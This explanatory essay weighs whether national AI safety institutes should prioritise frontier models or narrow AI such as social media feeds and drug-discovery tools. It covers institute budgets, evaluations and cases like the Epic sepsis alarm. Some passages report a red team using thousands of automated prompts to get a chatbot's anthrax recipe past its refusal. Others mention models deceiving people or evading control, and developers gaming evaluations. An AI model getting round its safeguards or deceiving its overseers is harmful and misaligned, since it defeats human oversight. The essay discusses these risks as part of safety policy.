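# Should a national AI safety body put frontier models before recommender systems and other narrow AI?

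## Frontier models, narrow AI and the public bodies that study them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and at least six other jurisdictions have since set up similar bodies. Some are very small. Australia's, one of the newest, has a budget of about A$7.5 million a year, which is too little to examine every kind of AI.

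People disagree about where such a body should start. Those who hold the frontier-first view want it to concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On the deployed-systems view, AI already in use should have at least equal priority, and that includes narrow systems like the software that orders a social media feed. There is also a shared-remit view, on which government should cover both, within one body or by dividing the work among several. (A remit is the set of systems and risks that a public body has to cover.)

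### Where the line between them falls

The usual definitions go back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, which developers build in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on curated data so that it behaves as they want. Pre-training uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its core abilities.

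The models that meet this definition change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. A model remains just as capable of harm after better ones overtake it.

In the same paper, narrow AI means a system that performs well on one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess. The officials did not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or the image generator DALL·E 3 as frontier AI, because none of them can do as wide a variety of things as frontier models. Because this definition depends on breadth, it excludes even dangerous narrow systems. In a diagram of the summit's scope, however, the officials included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as bioengineering models, and excluded "low risk narrow systems" and general-purpose models below the frontier.

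In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They included in the frontier both general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A model that designs proteins fits that wording, but a social media feed is harder to place because the same sentence refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any harm a ranking algorithm does comes more from reach and repetition than from unusual technical ability.

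The declaration's signatories acknowledged that AI is already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They called these issues critically important, but mostly welcomed work on them in existing forums and focused their own agenda on frontier risk. Both sides of the later argument can therefore quote the declaration.

### How a feed ranks posts, and what drug-discovery AI does

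A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and selects or orders content accordingly. On a typical social media site it works in four steps:

1. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts similar users liked. This cuts millions of posts down to perhaps a few hundred.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it.
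3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results into a score, and sorts the posts by score. Companies usually adjust the order afterwards for variety, advertising and content rules.
4. The software records what the user does, and the company trains the next version of the model on those records.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, a company counts a like as one point and a comment as ten. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An angry political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the company cuts the weight on comments to one, the photo ranks first, with 0.21 against 0.11. Neither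 score measures whether the user is better off for having seen the post, unless the company adds a term for that.

Drug-discovery AI helps researchers find molecules that might become medicines. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and chemists could in principle make far more molecules than any laboratory could test. Researchers use AI to predict the protein's shape, to screen libraries of known molecules for ones likely to attach to it, or to generate new molecules and score them for properties such as potency and toxicity. The result is a shortlist of molecules that chemists still have to make, and a candidate medicine then has to pass laboratory, animal and human trials. Biological design models are closely related. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological material. Both kinds of AI are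 dual use, meaning that they can be used for good or harm. For example, someone could reverse the toxicity scoring in a molecule generator so that it looks for poisons instead of avoiding them.

### What an AI safety institute can and cannot do

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the new body the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It also gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The department named four early subjects for these tests:

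- abilities that would help a criminal or an attacker
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of safeguards
- loss of human control

In its closing definitions, DSIT included narrow AI in the scope "if the narrow system has high potential for harm", so the British institute has had formal permission to study narrow systems from the beginning. DSIT also listed, as possible research, ways to reduce the filter-bubble effects of personalised assistants, which is about as close as it came to recommender systems.

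Much of the testing is adversarial. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes members of the institute's red team, the group that plays the attacker, asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. A company can use a result like that to repair its safeguards, and ministers can use it to judge how far to trust those safeguards. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run some tests of this sort, because those that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge.

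The institute has no power to act on what it finds. DSIT said that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its access to unreleased models began with voluntary pledges from the leading companies. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised this weakness in the House of Commons in May 2026. According to Westminster Brief, she said that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement as a whole, but a weaker one of the institute's testing, since the institute could have found the fault and still been unable to stop the release.

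Other governments copied the design. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British and American institutes with the one Japan set up in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers or general responsibility for AI in their countries. Canada, France and Singapore built or adapted bodies with similar functions. The European Union's AI Office does the work of an institute and also regulates the AI market. Araujo and colleagues also recorded an early criticism that the first three institutes risked neglecting matters such as fairness and bias by specialising in safety.

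Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but announced its own institute only in late 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers Ayres and Charlton presented it as the government's hub of expertise, which would assess new AI capabilities and advise on where laws might need updating. They also promised it would be able to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, which sounds closer to enforcement than anything in the British design. But the institute, which is part of the industry department, describes its role as testing models, supporting regulators and helping shape how AI develops. Its remit covers both upstream risk, which comes from what a model can do and how its developers built it, and downstream harm, which people experience when someone uses an AI system in a particular setting.

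Enforcement may fall to a different body. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the Australian government has proposed a separate AI safety regulator after an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

### Budgets and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute, which Kyle (2025) renamed when he was technology secretary, is by far the largest of the national institutes. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), nearly twice the institute's annual budget.

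Australia's official figure is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year (Parliament of Australia, *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*). Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gave a total of A$29.4 million and asked whether it was enough.

| Country | Funding | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
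| Australia | A$29.8m over four years, then A$7.9m a year | – | Parliament of Australia |
| Canada | C$50m, over five years | – | Araujo and colleagues; Weatherall |
| Singapore | About A$11m a year | – | Weatherall |
| US | US$10m for 2024–25 | About a dozen in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |

A dash means the sources in that row give no staff number. The British and Australian figures are official. The rest are secondhand, and the American one dates from before the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Even so, the differences are too large to be the result of outdated figures. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, the British institute has between fifteen and twenty times the yearly budget of the Australian one. Singapore also spends more than Australia, though it has less than a quarter of the population. A priority that occupies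 one team at the British institute could occupy most of the Australian institute.

### Kind of system and timing of harm

People in this debate often confuse the question of which kind of system an institute should study with the question of whether the harm is happening now or may come later. Frontier and narrow systems each involve both present harms and possible future ones, though many people hear "frontier" as "future" and "narrow" as "present".

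| | Present harm | Prospective harm |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose or frontier model | A chatbot harms a teenager | A frontier model aids a major cyberattack |
| Narrow AI | A feed harms a user | Someone turns a molecule generator to poisons |

Present harm is as good a reason to study chatbots as it is to study recommender feeds. Weatherall's list of problems already affecting Australians includes chatbots that have isolated teenagers and encouraged harms. Present harm gives little support for studying drug-discovery AI, because the worry there is what somebody might someday do with it. The case for studying it rests on rare and severe events, much like the case that people who would put frontier models first make about cyberattacks. Recommender systems and drug-discovery AI are both called narrow AI, but the case for studying each needs its own evidence.

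The top row also needs a caveat, because a company may run a chatbot on a cheaper model well below the frontier. Such a model would fall outside the summit's 2023 scope no matter how much harm the chatbot did.

Harms can also move from prospective to present, and it would be odd to keep describing AI-assisted cyberattacks as purely prospective. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, where the prime minister told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Neither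 statement gives the number of attacks, the damage or the models involved, so a major attack that depended on a frontier model may still lie ahead.

### What "prioritise" can mean

"Prioritise" is just as ambiguous, since a government can put something first in at least five ways: with money, staff, testing, legislation or political attention. Money is the easiest to track, but it doesn't have to go through the institute. In the package that gave the British institute its extra £120 million, HM Treasury also announced £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Ministers can raise the priority of a biological risk this way without changing the institute's remit.

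Staff and testing are harder to expand quickly. Someone who can break a chatbot's safeguards may know little about measuring how a feed affects its users over a year. The two kinds of testing also need different access. A frontier developer can hand over a model before release, but a feed changes whenever the company adjusts its weights, and an institute would need records from the live platform to study its effects.

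The British government's priorities look different in legislation, which is a matter for parliament. In DSIT's annual report the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called children's online safety a personal priority and pointed to the decision to ban social media companies from serving under-16s. Political attention has lately shifted towards frontier models. Burnham told the November hearing that AI would be at the very top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and most of what followed concerned frontier developers and whether humans can keep control of their systems. Britain therefore puts frontier models first in its institute's testing and in its diplomacy, but it is doubtful that it does so in its lawmaking. The trade-off is sharpest in staff and testing time, because evaluators who are testing a chatbot are not available to test a social media feed.

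## The case for concentrating on frontier models

People who hold the frontier-first view would keep most of those evaluators on the chatbot. No single author makes the whole case for this. Parts of it appear in the British institute's founding paper, in research on AI regulation, and in advice that two Australian researchers gave when their own institute was announced. Put together, it runs like this:

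1. The worst outcomes from frontier models are far larger than the worst outcomes from narrow systems.
2. One general model feeds thousands of products, so a developer who repairs a fault in the model repairs it in all of them.
3. Only a handful of developers build these models, so a small public body can reach them.
4. No sector regulator (an authority with legal powers over one field, such as medicines) is responsible for risks that cross every sector.
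5. Some tests need classified knowledge that only a state holds.
6. Capabilities change within months, so government must look early.
7. A body with a small budget and scarce specialists will fail if it spreads itself across every kind of AI.

A safety institute should therefore concentrate on frontier models.

The first six premises are reasons to study frontier models, but a government with enough money and staff could accept all six and study social media feeds as well. Only the seventh makes a choice necessary. The argument doesn't rest entirely on the first premise, because someone who thinks the two kinds of system are about equally dangerous could still put frontier models first on the grounds that nobody else in government is examining them.

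### Severe harm and little warning

The first premise is that frontier models could do more harm in the worst case than narrow AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term "frontier model" to models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Several of the paper's 24 authors were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to the paper, the models then in use did not yet appear to have such abilities, so the premise was a forecast in 2023, and only test results since then can show how accurate it was.

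To set priorities by worst case, a safety body needs some estimate of how likely that case is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe involving a frontier model would do a thousand times as much harm as social media feeds do in a year. If its chance is one in a hundred each year, the expected annual harm is ten times that of the feeds. If its chance is one in ten thousand, the expected annual harm is a tenth of theirs. People who agree about how bad the worst case would be can therefore disagree about what to study first.

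The sixth premise, about speed, is why holders of this view don't want to wait for better estimates. British policy changed quickly in 2023. In March, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of AI regulation in Britain, the government said it would be premature to regulate the models behind chatbots. By November it had set up an institute to test them. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to DSIT's founding paper, and the mission of minimising surprise was a response to that release.

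Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers were making their algorithms about 400% more efficient each year while computing also became cheaper. An ability that is expensive today should therefore cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months, and many more people will be able to afford it. On this reasoning, a government that tests frontier models can see what abilities criminals and small groups will have a year later.

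Copying can spread a model beyond its developer's control within days. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recorded that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. If a government discovers a dangerous ability after a model's weights have spread this way, it cannot recall the model.

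More recently, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) described early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and predicted problems that existing institutions are not equipped to handle. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how governments respond, though warning about its own products is not an easy way to sell them.

### One model behind many products

A frontier developer usually sells other companies access to its model for use in their own software, so the same model may power a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking tool. Ball gave the example of an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law deals only with uses of AI, the police have to pursue each fraud separately, while the developer has little or no duty to prevent the next one. The developer could stop many of them at once by changing the model or monitoring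 its customers.

This argument also has an economic version for countries whose companies mostly build on other people's models. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that rules for frontier models let British firms use those models without worrying about safety risks, and place the burden on large foreign developers instead of domestic start-ups.

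That claim is too strong, because a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe product. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, objected that many risks depend on who uses a model, for what purpose and in what larger system. If a model writes an accurate summary but a hospital's software attaches it to the wrong patient's record, the model's developer can't fix the fault. Even people who favour frontier regulation concede much of this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that describing safety as a property of a model is often unhelpful.

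Repairs also don't reach copies that people have already downloaded, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Supporters reply that some faults are in the model itself, and that nobody further down the chain is well placed to find them. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a model that has learned during training to deceive people. A company that builds a help desk on it has little chance of detecting this, and may be among those deceived. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen also comes with the model into every product, unless a safeguard blocks it. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, which is a reason to test before release, when they can still decide not to publish. The original premise therefore narrows to the claim that upstream testing is the best way to catch certain serious faults but cannot make thousands of products safe.

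### A handful of developers

The third premise comes mainly from Ball, who argued that because few firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a large increase in the state's capacity. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. By contrast, the companies that use AI to sort job applications would be very hard even to count. Ball also expected smaller developers to copy the leaders' safety practices, so pressure on a few firms would influence the rest.

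Ball was writing about law, and did not want a central government regulator. He proposed that private bodies, licensed by government, certify developers who volunteer. An institute without legal powers has to rely on companies' cooperation, but this approach has had some success. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said the British institute began large-scale tests as soon as the company gave it access to a model.

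The number of developers may not stay small, however. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals partly relied on frontier models remaining expensive, and that a different approach might be best if millions of people could build one. Caputo (2025) argued that this problem was already emerging. For several years, developers had improved models mainly by using more computing power in pre-training, so regulators could track chips and roughly predict each new model's capabilities, but there was growing evidence that this period was ending.

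OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, shows the difficulty of using training compute to identify capable models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to reason at length before replying. Though small, it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A 2024 California bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train, and o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

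Their answer was to track companies instead of training runs. A rule covering every firm that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research would have included o1-mini, because it came from the same developer as the large models. The rule would work less well against cheap imitation, or against a developer in a country that doesn't cooperate. An institute can test a foreign model without permission if the developer publishes the weights, and DSIT included openly released systems in its plans from the beginning. But the institute can't make that developer fix the problems it finds.

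An institute also becomes dependent on frontier developers because there are so few of them. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that close relations with companies might affect the institutes' impartiality. They suggested more transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies. That would reduce the harm a captured institute could do, but the institute would still need the companies' goodwill to see a model before release.

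### Risks outside any sector

Araujo and colleagues state the fourth premise most plainly. They thought that agencies which already know a sector would deal better with AI's effects there, but that the most advanced models still warranted a dedicated body because they change so quickly. Anderljung and colleagues explained why sector rules would miss some severe risks. Rules for hospitals or power stations apply to users whom a regulator can identify in advance, but criminals and hostile states can also use a general-purpose model without seeking any regulator's permission.

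The Tony Blair Institute's contributors wanted Britain to strengthen its sector regulators, but they still described public-safety risks from highly capable general-purpose models as a critical gap. The case for putting frontier models first also assumes, though its supporters discuss this less, that sector regulators are dealing with narrow AI reasonably well. If those regulators aren't, there is a gap in narrow AI too.

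### Tests that need state secrets

The fifth premise comes from DSIT's claim that only governments can run certain national-security tests. An evaluator judging whether a chatbot's advice on building a weapon is dangerous has to know which steps most people fail at and which details are already public. For some weapons, the state keeps that knowledge secret, so a company can't write the test or mark the answers by itself. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist named cybersecurity and nuclear technology as fields where government has particular expertise. The Australian institute can draw on some of that expertise because it works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*.

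This premise is flawed because the need for secrecy depends on the subject being tested, not the type of model. An evaluator who knows which changes make a virus more dangerous could use that knowledge to test either a chatbot or a biological design model. Much of an institute's other work, such as measuring bias or manipulation, needs no secrets. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors warned against defining the British institute's role solely in national-security terms.

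A defender of the premise can reply that an institute should start with work nobody else can do, and DSIT said its research would concentrate on work that universities and companies could not or would not take on. Measuring what a feed does to its users requires access to the platform's data but not security clearance, so a university or regulator with that access could do it. I think this is a good reason to put chatbots ahead of feeds, but it is hardly a reason to put chatbots ahead of biological design models.

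### A small budget

The seventh premise matters most in Australia, whose institute has a small fraction of the British institute's funding. On 25 November 2025, the day the government announced the institute, a campaign group published a statement from Michael Noetel, an associate professor at the University of Queensland. He said that other parts of government were already working on current AI risks and on encouraging adoption, so the institute needed a leader focused on the safety of frontier AI. He said the leader also needed "credibility in Silicon Valley" to recruit scarce staff and negotiate with AI companies for access. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* also reported these remarks.

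Alexander Saeri, who researches AI governance, wanted Australia's AI Safety Institute to have a mission statement centred on frontier risks and enough money for specialists and computing power. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Saeri said all of AI's challenges deserved attention, but the institute had to focus on those likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm.

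The release also cited a survey led by Noetel in which 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had such an institute. This is evidence of support for an institute, but not for any particular research focus.

Ball made a similar case about the American institute in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in March 2025, soon after the institute's staff were threatened with dismissal. The Biden administration had used "AI safety" to mean everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. Ball thought this breadth made an effective programme impossible and turned AI safety into a partisan quarrel, which also endangered the institute's work on catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected officials' time, attention and technical skill to stay scarce even with an unlimited budget, so more money would not fully solve the problem.

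But scarce resources are only a reason to specialise, and a small body could specialise in recommender systems instead. Frontier testing may be a poor choice for a small country. Araujo and colleagues thought Canada's institute was unlikely to work at the forefront of testing, given its resources and its access to companies, and Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its own. They also expected diminishing returns as more institutes ran the same general tests. Australia could read Britain's results and spend its own money on a problem Britain neglects.

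Supporters of a frontier focus reply that a government needs its own experts to understand another country's results and notice what is missing from them. They also argue that an institute can specialise within frontier safety. Araujo and colleagues, for example, proposed that countries important to the chip industry, such as Japan and the Netherlands, work on the governance of computing power. These arguments justify keeping a competent frontier team in a small institute, but they don't show that the team should take up most of the budget. The institutes that most need to specialise are also the least able to test frontier models well.

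Australia has done part of what Noetel and Saeri wanted. The industry department says the institute's monitoring of new capabilities focuses on advanced and frontier models, although the institute's remit still includes downstream harm.

### Why feeds and drug molecules are left out

The case for concentrating on frontier models doesn't depend on narrow AI being harmless. Anderljung and colleagues excluded even dangerous narrow models from their definition because existing laws should already cover the people who develop them. Someone who trains a model to find the most toxic compounds or the most virulent pathogens intends the danger or can at least foresee it, so a court can assign blame more easily than it could to the developer of a chatbot with an unexpected ability. Where the laws don't clearly apply, the paper called changing them "appropriate and urgent". It also called for urgent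 action on the risks of AI already in use.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball described AlphaFold and Evo, a model that analyses DNA sequences, as "narrow superintelligences". He and Ramakrishnan left narrow systems out of their proposal but did not judge them safe, and they accepted that harmful uses of AI might need new laws. Toner and Fist were less comfortable separating frontier models from narrow systems. They thought it was an open question how to handle models like AlphaFold, because advanced versions could pose serious risks, and they warned that a policy limited to frontier models would neglect discrimination and disinformation.

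Recommender systems share two of the features that make frontier models attractive to study. A few companies run the largest feeds, and each can change what all its users see by changing one weight in its ranking formula. The second and third premises therefore give little reason to prefer frontier models. The case for leaving feeds out depends on the claims that their worst case is less catastrophic, that other regulators are responsible for them, and that testing them requires no secret knowledge.

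Drug-discovery AI and biological design models could be catastrophic in the worst case, and secret knowledge would help in testing them, but their developers are harder to list than those of frontier models. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and two years later a varied group of researchers released OpenFold, a similarly capable model that anyone could download. A small institute can't visit every laboratory that might do the same, but it could test the few most capable biological models. Someone who puts frontier models first because of catastrophic risk has much more reason to make an exception for these models than for a social media feed.

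## The case for giving priority to AI already in use

Most people who hold the deployed-systems view usually cite programs that score people, and say little about biological models. These programs include software that ranks job applicants, prices loans or picks out families for social workers to investigate. Legislators in California call them automated decision systems. A typical one learns from past cases to predict one thing about a new case, so it is narrow AI by any definition.

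### Harm that has already happened

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and experts sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published long extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories complained that the summit focused on remote dangers while employers were already using algorithms to fire people and lenders were profiling people by postcode. They wrote that for many millions of people, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now".

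A more recent comparison comes from a briefing for state legislators, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). The committee called the risks of automated decision systems concrete and common. It called those of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Its examples of narrow systems that failed include:

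- **Child welfare.** In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted a tool to predict which families social workers should investigate. Its training data covered only low-income families who used public services, so it picked out poor families disproportionately.
- **Exam grades.** When the pandemic cancelled the International Baccalaureate exams in 2020, the organisers used an algorithm to predict grades. It gave failing grades disproportionately to low-income students.
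- **Health care.** A 2019 study found that a tool for identifying high-risk patients scored Black patients lower than White patients who were equally at risk. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions.
- **Beaches.** In 2022 Toronto used a tool to predict unsafe bacteria levels. Beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the tool.

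These programs did damage without unusual technical ability. A faulty scoring program repeats the same mistake on everyone it scores, so it can affect more people than a prejudiced manager in one office.

In some of the committee's other examples, someone prevented the harm. Amazon decided in 2015 not to automate its hiring after noticing that its system excluded women. One hospital found during testing that a model for pneumonia patients would have sent asthmatics home. The model had learned that asthmatics seldom die of pneumonia, which was true only because hospitals automatically give them extra care. These cases are still a good argument for testing narrow systems, because the tests worked.

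People who would put frontier models first can accept all of this and still argue that a safety body should set its priorities by the harm it can prevent in future. The committee described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may waste its effort, but one that waits for proof may be too late. The contrast it drew in May 2025 has also weakened, now that the British government reports AI-assisted cyberattacks on public bodies. Because the committee gave no total for the people harmed by automated decisions, nobody can use its paper to compare present harm with the expected harm from a catastrophe.

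### Three weaknesses in testing models

*Safety first?* (2024) makes the most detailed case that testing a frontier model can't show that every product built on it is safe. If testing could show this, a safety institute could protect the public without looking at the products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published the paper just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. After speaking to dozens of people who work on evaluations, its researchers accepted that evaluations are of some use for exploring what a model can do, but gave three reasons why they fall short as evidence of safety.

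Developers can game evaluation methods. A company can train its model on the test questions or choose tests that the model does well on. The methods also cover some risks better than others, and are especially poor at measuring effects on minorities.

The model that a safety body tests may differ from the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the government examines one version and the company builds another into products with billions of users.

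The third reason, which the researchers thought the most fundamental, is that safety depends on the setting. A regulator testing a medicine knows fairly well who will take it and how. Someone testing GPT-4 doesn't know whether a business will use it to write advertisements or to advise patients, and can learn little from the test about the safety of either product.

Secrecy partly addresses the first reason. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the British institute keeps some details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. This also makes its tests harder for outsiders to check. An institute can address the second reason by testing again after release, if it has the staff. Access was a serious obstacle in 2024, when three of the four major developers had reportedly failed to give the British institute their latest models before release.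 The institute has since tested more than 30 models, but that total doesn't show how many it tested before release.

The comparison with medicines has critics. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that many proposed policies fail to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. Unlike a medicine, which harms nobody until somebody takes it, a model that can break into computer systems could do harm inside the developer's laboratory, before there is a product or setting to assess.

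### Whether safety is a property of a model

Two months earlier, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the argument about settings in more general terms in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tempts the reader to click on a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that writes the email. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all.

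They made a similar point about biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be terrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They think the main defences belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

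Safety engineers have long assessed systems together with the conditions they will operate in. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explained in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that for a self-driving car, these include the road layout, speed limits and weather. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) drew on the same tradition in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* to argue that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. They cited what the engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility", the idea that because software can do almost anything, its makers often cannot say what it should do, or even what it should not do.

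Narayanan and Kapoor, however, were writing mainly about misuse, and they made exceptions for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used. They also wanted red teams to continue, preferably led by outsiders, to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models. That aim is close to the British institute's founding mission of minimising surprise.

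In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The phishing example is also weaker now, because an AI agent that finds the victim, writes the email and builds the false web page has most of the context that the model in the example lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves named an automated attack of this kind as something red teams should look for.

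An institute could accept that AI should be tested where people use it without turning to narrow AI. It could study chatbots in schools and clinics instead of in a laboratory, because the argument is about how to test and applies as much to general models as to narrow ones.

### The sepsis alarm

A hospital alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, shows how much a narrow system's setting can matter. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, released a program that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes, calculates a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The first version was far simpler than a frontier model. It multiplied facts about the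 patient by fixed weights and added up the results.

The usual measure of such a program is how often it gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis when it scores a pair of patients, one who develops sepsis and one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

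The program missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those alerts were right. In every 1,000 hospital stays, it flagged roughly 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed about 44 others who had it.

Singh traced the gap to two choices Epic made when developing the program. Epic defined sepsis as whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing varies between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the program learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the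 one that matters to patients.

A later study of 77,000 patients showed the problem with timing more clearly. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the program scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 53% on predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The program looked accurate largely because it was detecting what doctors already suspected.

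Somebody who had only the program and a set of old records could have found some of these faults:

| Fault | Could a test of the model alone have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Poor at telling who had sepsis | Yes, with a clinical definition in place of billing codes |
| Relied on doctors' suspicions | Yes, if the records showed when staff ordered tests and drugs |
| Worked worse in some hospitals | Only with records from those hospitals |
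| Too many false alerts | Partly: a tester can count alerts but not see how staff respond |
| Did or didn't save lives | No |

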